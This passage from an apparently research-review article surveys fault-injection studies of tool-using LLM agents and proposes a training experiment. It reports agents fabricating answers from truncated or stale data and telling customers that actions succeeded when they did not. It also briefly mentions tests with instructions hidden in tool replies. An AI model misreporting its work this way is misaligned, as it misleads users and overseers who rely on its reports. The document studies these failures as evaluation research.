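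Exact repeats may be rare. In Kraishan's trials, agents made three or more identical calls in a row after at most 1.8% of faults. But they called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5–22.2% of faults, usually with changed arguments, so repeated calls to the same tool are worth counting too.

### Four agents and 2,100 faulted runs

Kaynar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 multi-step tasks. The agents worked with real files, a small database, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task ran three times with every fault that suited it. The table gives the percentage of faulted runs, rounded to whole numbers:

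| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 19 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 6 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The two would seem about equally safe from the first column alone. The last column slightly overstates how often the agents failed honestly, because it also counts runs that produced no answer.

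The kind of fault mattered even more than the choice of agent:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success (truncated data) | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| Malformed output | 56 | 16 | 28 |
| Permission denied | 7 | 15 | 78 |
| Timeout | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Network error | 58 | 14 | 28 |
| Sign-in required | 33 | 13 | 53 |
| Failed command | 56 | 11 | 33 |
| Not found | 59 | 11 | 30 |
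| Locked database | 55 | 6 | 39 |

The agents mostly said so when the system refused access outright, but they often gave a wrong answer as fact when it returned half the data with no error. Truncated data caused the most fabrication for every agent, with a rate of 27.2% for DeepSeek.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts degraded data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. Agents received truncated or malformed replies in 609 runs. In 554 of those runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in fabrication.

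The best evidence for this account is an experiment that changed only the contents of the faulty reply, keeping the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault the same. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a denial. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed, at 37% and 33%, so this account explains less of the weakest agent's behavior.

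The retry counts are less convincing. Agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% of runs where they retried it at most once. But a call that returns truncated data never visibly fails, so nearly all the truncated-data runs fall in the second group and raise its rate. When the system denied access, agents fabricated in 11–15% of runs regardless of how often they retried.

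The headline figures count any wrong answer stated as fact as "fabricated", even if the agent only added up the rows it received and invented nothing. The figure for truncated data, 38.3% before rounding, is therefore better read as how often agents passed on a wrong answer. That figure also includes runs with intact data. Of the 324 runs planned with this fault, the fault never fired in 17 and changed nothing in another 84. If none of those 101 runs ended in a wrong answer, the rate among the other 223 would be about 56%. The published outcomes cover only runs with a planned fault, so they don't show how often the same agents gave wrong answers when every tool worked.

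The researchers checked answers afterwards with a stronger model that watched for errors and code that looked for the answer's figures in the tool replies. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall. The checks helped least with truncated data, where fabrication was most common and fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total of the wrong rows still matches the replies.

### Errors that agents notice and errors they miss

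Kraishan asked more narrowly whether the agent noticed the fault. Six models, paired by family, attempted 24 tasks from BFCL. In the 1,694 trials Kraishan kept, a language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem, without being told whether there was one.

| Reply | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

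If agents complain about a quarter of the correct replies (last row), some of the 58.8% in the row above is probably luck. Scores for timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments were within half a point of each other, even though these failures call for different responses. The scores seem to depend on whether the reply contains an error message.

Noticing a fault was different from recovering from it. Kraishan counted a recovery when the trial ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, from 63.3% to 39.9%. With wrong values, the rate was still 60.4%, because they changed what the agent read but not what it wrote. A grader that checked only the final database would have missed these errors, which is a good reason to grade the refund agent's message to the customer as well as the order table.

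In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Their software records a run with working tools, then replays it with one tool reply changed, so the agent's behaviour is the same in both runs up to that point. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults, and scored whether the agent handled the fault properly. Of the five configurations tested, DeepSeek did best, passing 105 scenarios, and Llama did worst, passing 77.

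On average, the agents passed 92% of scenarios in which a tool failed openly and 92% of security scenarios, such as those with instructions hidden in a reply. They passed only 48% of scenarios in which the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one of these, the user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year attached. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current.

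Automatic retries raised Llama's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but left its pass rate on stale data at three or four in ten. The researchers treat the weakness on bad data as a hypothesis, since they wrote those scenarios themselves. The hypothesis is fairly safe by now, because Sethi and colleagues found the same split when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions whose answers the tool never supplied. When the tool's reply had an error status, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, it invented one or the other 45.3% of the time.

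The original `issue_refund`, with its unconditional success message, belongs on the wrong side of this divide.

### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues compared two open models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran 25 tasks three times in each of three agent frameworks under three conditions: without the fault injector, with the injector on but idle, and with faults injected, for a total of 1,350 runs. The idle condition is sensible because it tests whether the injector itself does harm.

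Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller model did, and it finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, slightly fewer than the smaller model's 95.6%. The paper's title says that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

The data don't show whether either model handles faults better. The estimated difference in the share of the score retained under faults is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.39 to +0.37. The two models together retained only about 0.40, so a large difference in either direction remains possible. They also scored nearly the same without faults, so comparing them is a poor test of whether more capable models cope better.

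The scoring also gave almost no credit for honestly reporting a failure, which was often the best answer available because 91% of the fault mixture is permanent. In one run, the agent explained that its map search wasn't working and offered to try something else, and it scored 0. In another, the agent did unit conversions from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A larger model could therefore have been much more honest without the test showing it.

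Kaynar and colleagues found that the larger Llama recovered more often and fabricated less than the smaller one. Sethi and colleagues also saw more fabrication from smaller models. Neither result establishes that larger models are better at handling failure specifically, because they also make fewer mistakes when tools work. A fair test would compare clean and faulted runs at several model sizes and count honest failures separately.

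### Why similar tests give different numbers

| Study | How long a fault lasts | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Half of retries work, or none do | A correct answer, with honest failures counted separately |
| Kraishan | One call | Noticing the fault; separately, ending as a clean run does |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Usually the whole task | Completing the task, as rated by a language model |
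| Mazumder and Lia | One reply | Handling the fault properly, finished or not |

How long the faults lasted probably explains the largest disagreement. Timeouts barely affected Kraishan's agents, whose next call succeeded, while Iannillo and colleagues' agents lost 60% of their score to faults that mostly never cleared.

Truncated data was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study but one of the mildest in Sethi and colleagues', at 3.5%. The two studies truncated data differently. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was missing. Kaynar and colleagues left half the rows of a table, which the model could still add up to a total.

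The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action. In Kraishan's pairs of models, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action more often. The measure may explain part of this, because it relies on what the agent writes. A reasoning model that spotted a fault and changed course without mentioning it would count as not having noticed. The paired models also differ in training, whereas Kaynar and colleagues changed only the instructions.

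### What the agent could have known

Gurram cites *SSCBench*, in which He, Dong and colleagues (2026) question how much fault-injection tests prove. They point out that to say an agent trusted a false reply despite the evidence, a tester has to show that the evidence reached the agent before it acted. Planting the fault doesn't show this, because the agent chooses which tools to call and may never see the evidence.

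One of their faults is very close to the original refund mock. An agent asks to change a flight reservation, the tool replies "success", and the reservation stays as it was. Looking the reservation up would reveal the problem. In the main set of 141 runs, agents relied on the false success in 101:

| When the contrary evidence arrived | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the agent relied on the false success | 17 |
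| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The fault misled agents in 72% of runs, but only the 17 runs in the first row show an agent overlooking evidence it already had. The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked it up in its 30 runs.

He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation back, and the number of agents that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. None of those 18 did it in time. The number of runs that relied on the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

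The critique is right, but it weakens these tests less than it first appears to. Testers can't claim that agents ignore evidence unless they record what the agents had seen. For permissive mocks, it is more useful to know whether agents look for evidence at all, and the 57 runs without any contrary evidence show this directly. Whether agents should look depends on how often the real service's success messages are wrong; if that happens once in a million calls, checking every refund wastes time.

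The protocol now has to keep the wording of tools and prompts the same for all the agents being compared, because a single cue can outweigh any difference in training. The log should also include the agent's messages in order, so the developer can tell whether the agent did a look-up before or after telling the customer about the refund. The function above ignores messages, so it would give full credit to an agent that checked too late.

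He and colleagues also recommend measuring correction separately from prevention. The agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence arrived late, but it was still repeating the claim at the end of 14 of the 17 runs in which the evidence arrived in time. A single "recovery" score would not distinguish correction from prevention, and neither figure measures whether anybody repaired the booking.

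Applying fixed rules and having people read a sample of runs is safer than using a language model for this analysis. In tests, a language model that had a description of the fault still wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

All these studies test finished models. They show that many agents assume success, but not where the agents learned to do so. None of the researchers varied the training environment, and developers of commercial models rarely describe their training environments in enough detail to check.

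A model could easily learn the habit in pretraining, before it uses a mock service. Code and documentation mostly show calls that work, and people who write answers to questions usually have an answer to give.

Prompting has a large effect too, and here there is direct evidence. Sethi and colleagues kept the model, the questions and the broken tool the same and changed the instructions:

| Instructions | Invented answers or false excuses (%) |
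|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.17 |
| "Base the answer on the tool's value" | 14.10 |
| The same, plus a required status line | 0.87 |

The first two descriptions are paraphrases. With the status line, the model must write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answers. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework, the rate was 24.67%, though that test used a slightly different procedure. The researchers also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

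A single instruction removed nearly all of the behaviour without any training. However, every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Paired tests can catch such a model because the tools work in the clean half of each pair.

Other prompts had much less effect. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't improve when data was truncated. Kraishan told two models to check each result, and they noticed no more faults than before. Instructions can apparently help an agent admit a failure it can see, but not detect one that looks like a normal result.

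The software around the model can also produce false reports. In Gurram's tests, some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs by commercial models in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format.

That bug also made Gemini-2.0-Flash look robust. It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so a corrupted argument raised its error rate by only 0.6 points, from 94.9%. Without the clean runs and the call log, it would have looked like the most robust agent in the test.

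OpenAgent comes closer to identifying the cause because it tested the same small model before and after training on tools that worked. But it compared training methods rather than mock APIs, so permissive mocks remain one of several possible explanations.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

The comparison of lenient and strict argument checks proposed earlier needs a second factor, which is whether the mock ever fails. Crossing the two gives four versions of the refund mock:

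| Mock | Bad arguments | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, always working | Accepted | None |
| Strict, always working | Refused | None |
| Lenient, sometimes failing | Accepted | In 20% of tasks |
| Strict, sometimes failing | Refused | In 20% of tasks |

Every agent starts from the same model and gets the same tasks, prompt, grader and number of updates. Differences between the agents therefore can't come from pretraining. The researchers also test the starting model without further training to see which habits it already had.

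The main measure should be fixed in advance, and a good choice is the share of faulted test runs in which the agent tells the customer that a refund went through when it didn't. The secondary measures are the invalid-call rate, duplicate refunds, timely read-backs and honest failures. All agents are tested on the same strict mock, which includes some faults that none of them practised, among them a false success. Each agent attempts every task with and without faults, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that requires the status line. If the status line closes the gap between the agents, the shop can fix the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt.

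The number of training runs matters more than the number of test tasks. Two agents trained on the same mock will differ by chance, so comparing one agent per mock can't separate the mock from luck. A rough formula for the number of training runs on each side of a comparison is:

$$K \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)$$

Here δ is the difference worth detecting, τ is the standard deviation between agents trained the same way, *p* is the rate of false reports and *m* is the number of test tasks. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level.

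Suppose *p* is 15%, *m* is 300 and τ is four percentage points. This value of τ is a guess, which a small pilot should replace. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about five training runs per side, after rounding up for the small sample, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 14. Testing on 3,000 tasks instead of 300 would reduce those 14 runs by only a couple.

Crossing the two factors reduces the number of training runs needed, because every run counts towards both questions. To measure the effect of failures, for instance, the researchers compare the two mocks that fail with the two that don't. Three training runs per mock (12 in all) are therefore enough to detect a ten-point difference, and seven per mock (28 in all) are enough to detect a five-point one. Testing the 12 trained agents and the starting model takes 15,600 rollouts, about as many as 20 training batches of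 800.

| Result for false reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher after the lenient, always-working mock than in the starting model or after the strict, failing one | The permissive mock made the habit worse |
| The same as in the starting model, but lower after mocks that fail | The habit came from earlier training, and the permissive mock left it alone |
| Higher after all four mocks | Training on refunds caused it, however strict the mock |
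| The same everywhere | The mock made little difference to this habit |

The agents also have to be comparable on ordinary refunds. A strict mock gives the policy more informative groups, so the agent trained on it may be better at handling refunds in general after the same number of updates. The researchers should report success on clean tasks beside every other measure, and repeat the main comparison between agents with the same clean success rate.

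If strict checking does help, a follow-up could add a condition that uses the lenient mock but penalizes malformed calls. The experiment would also need to be repeated with a stronger starting model, because a mock that always reports success can do much less harm to a model that already reads every refund back.
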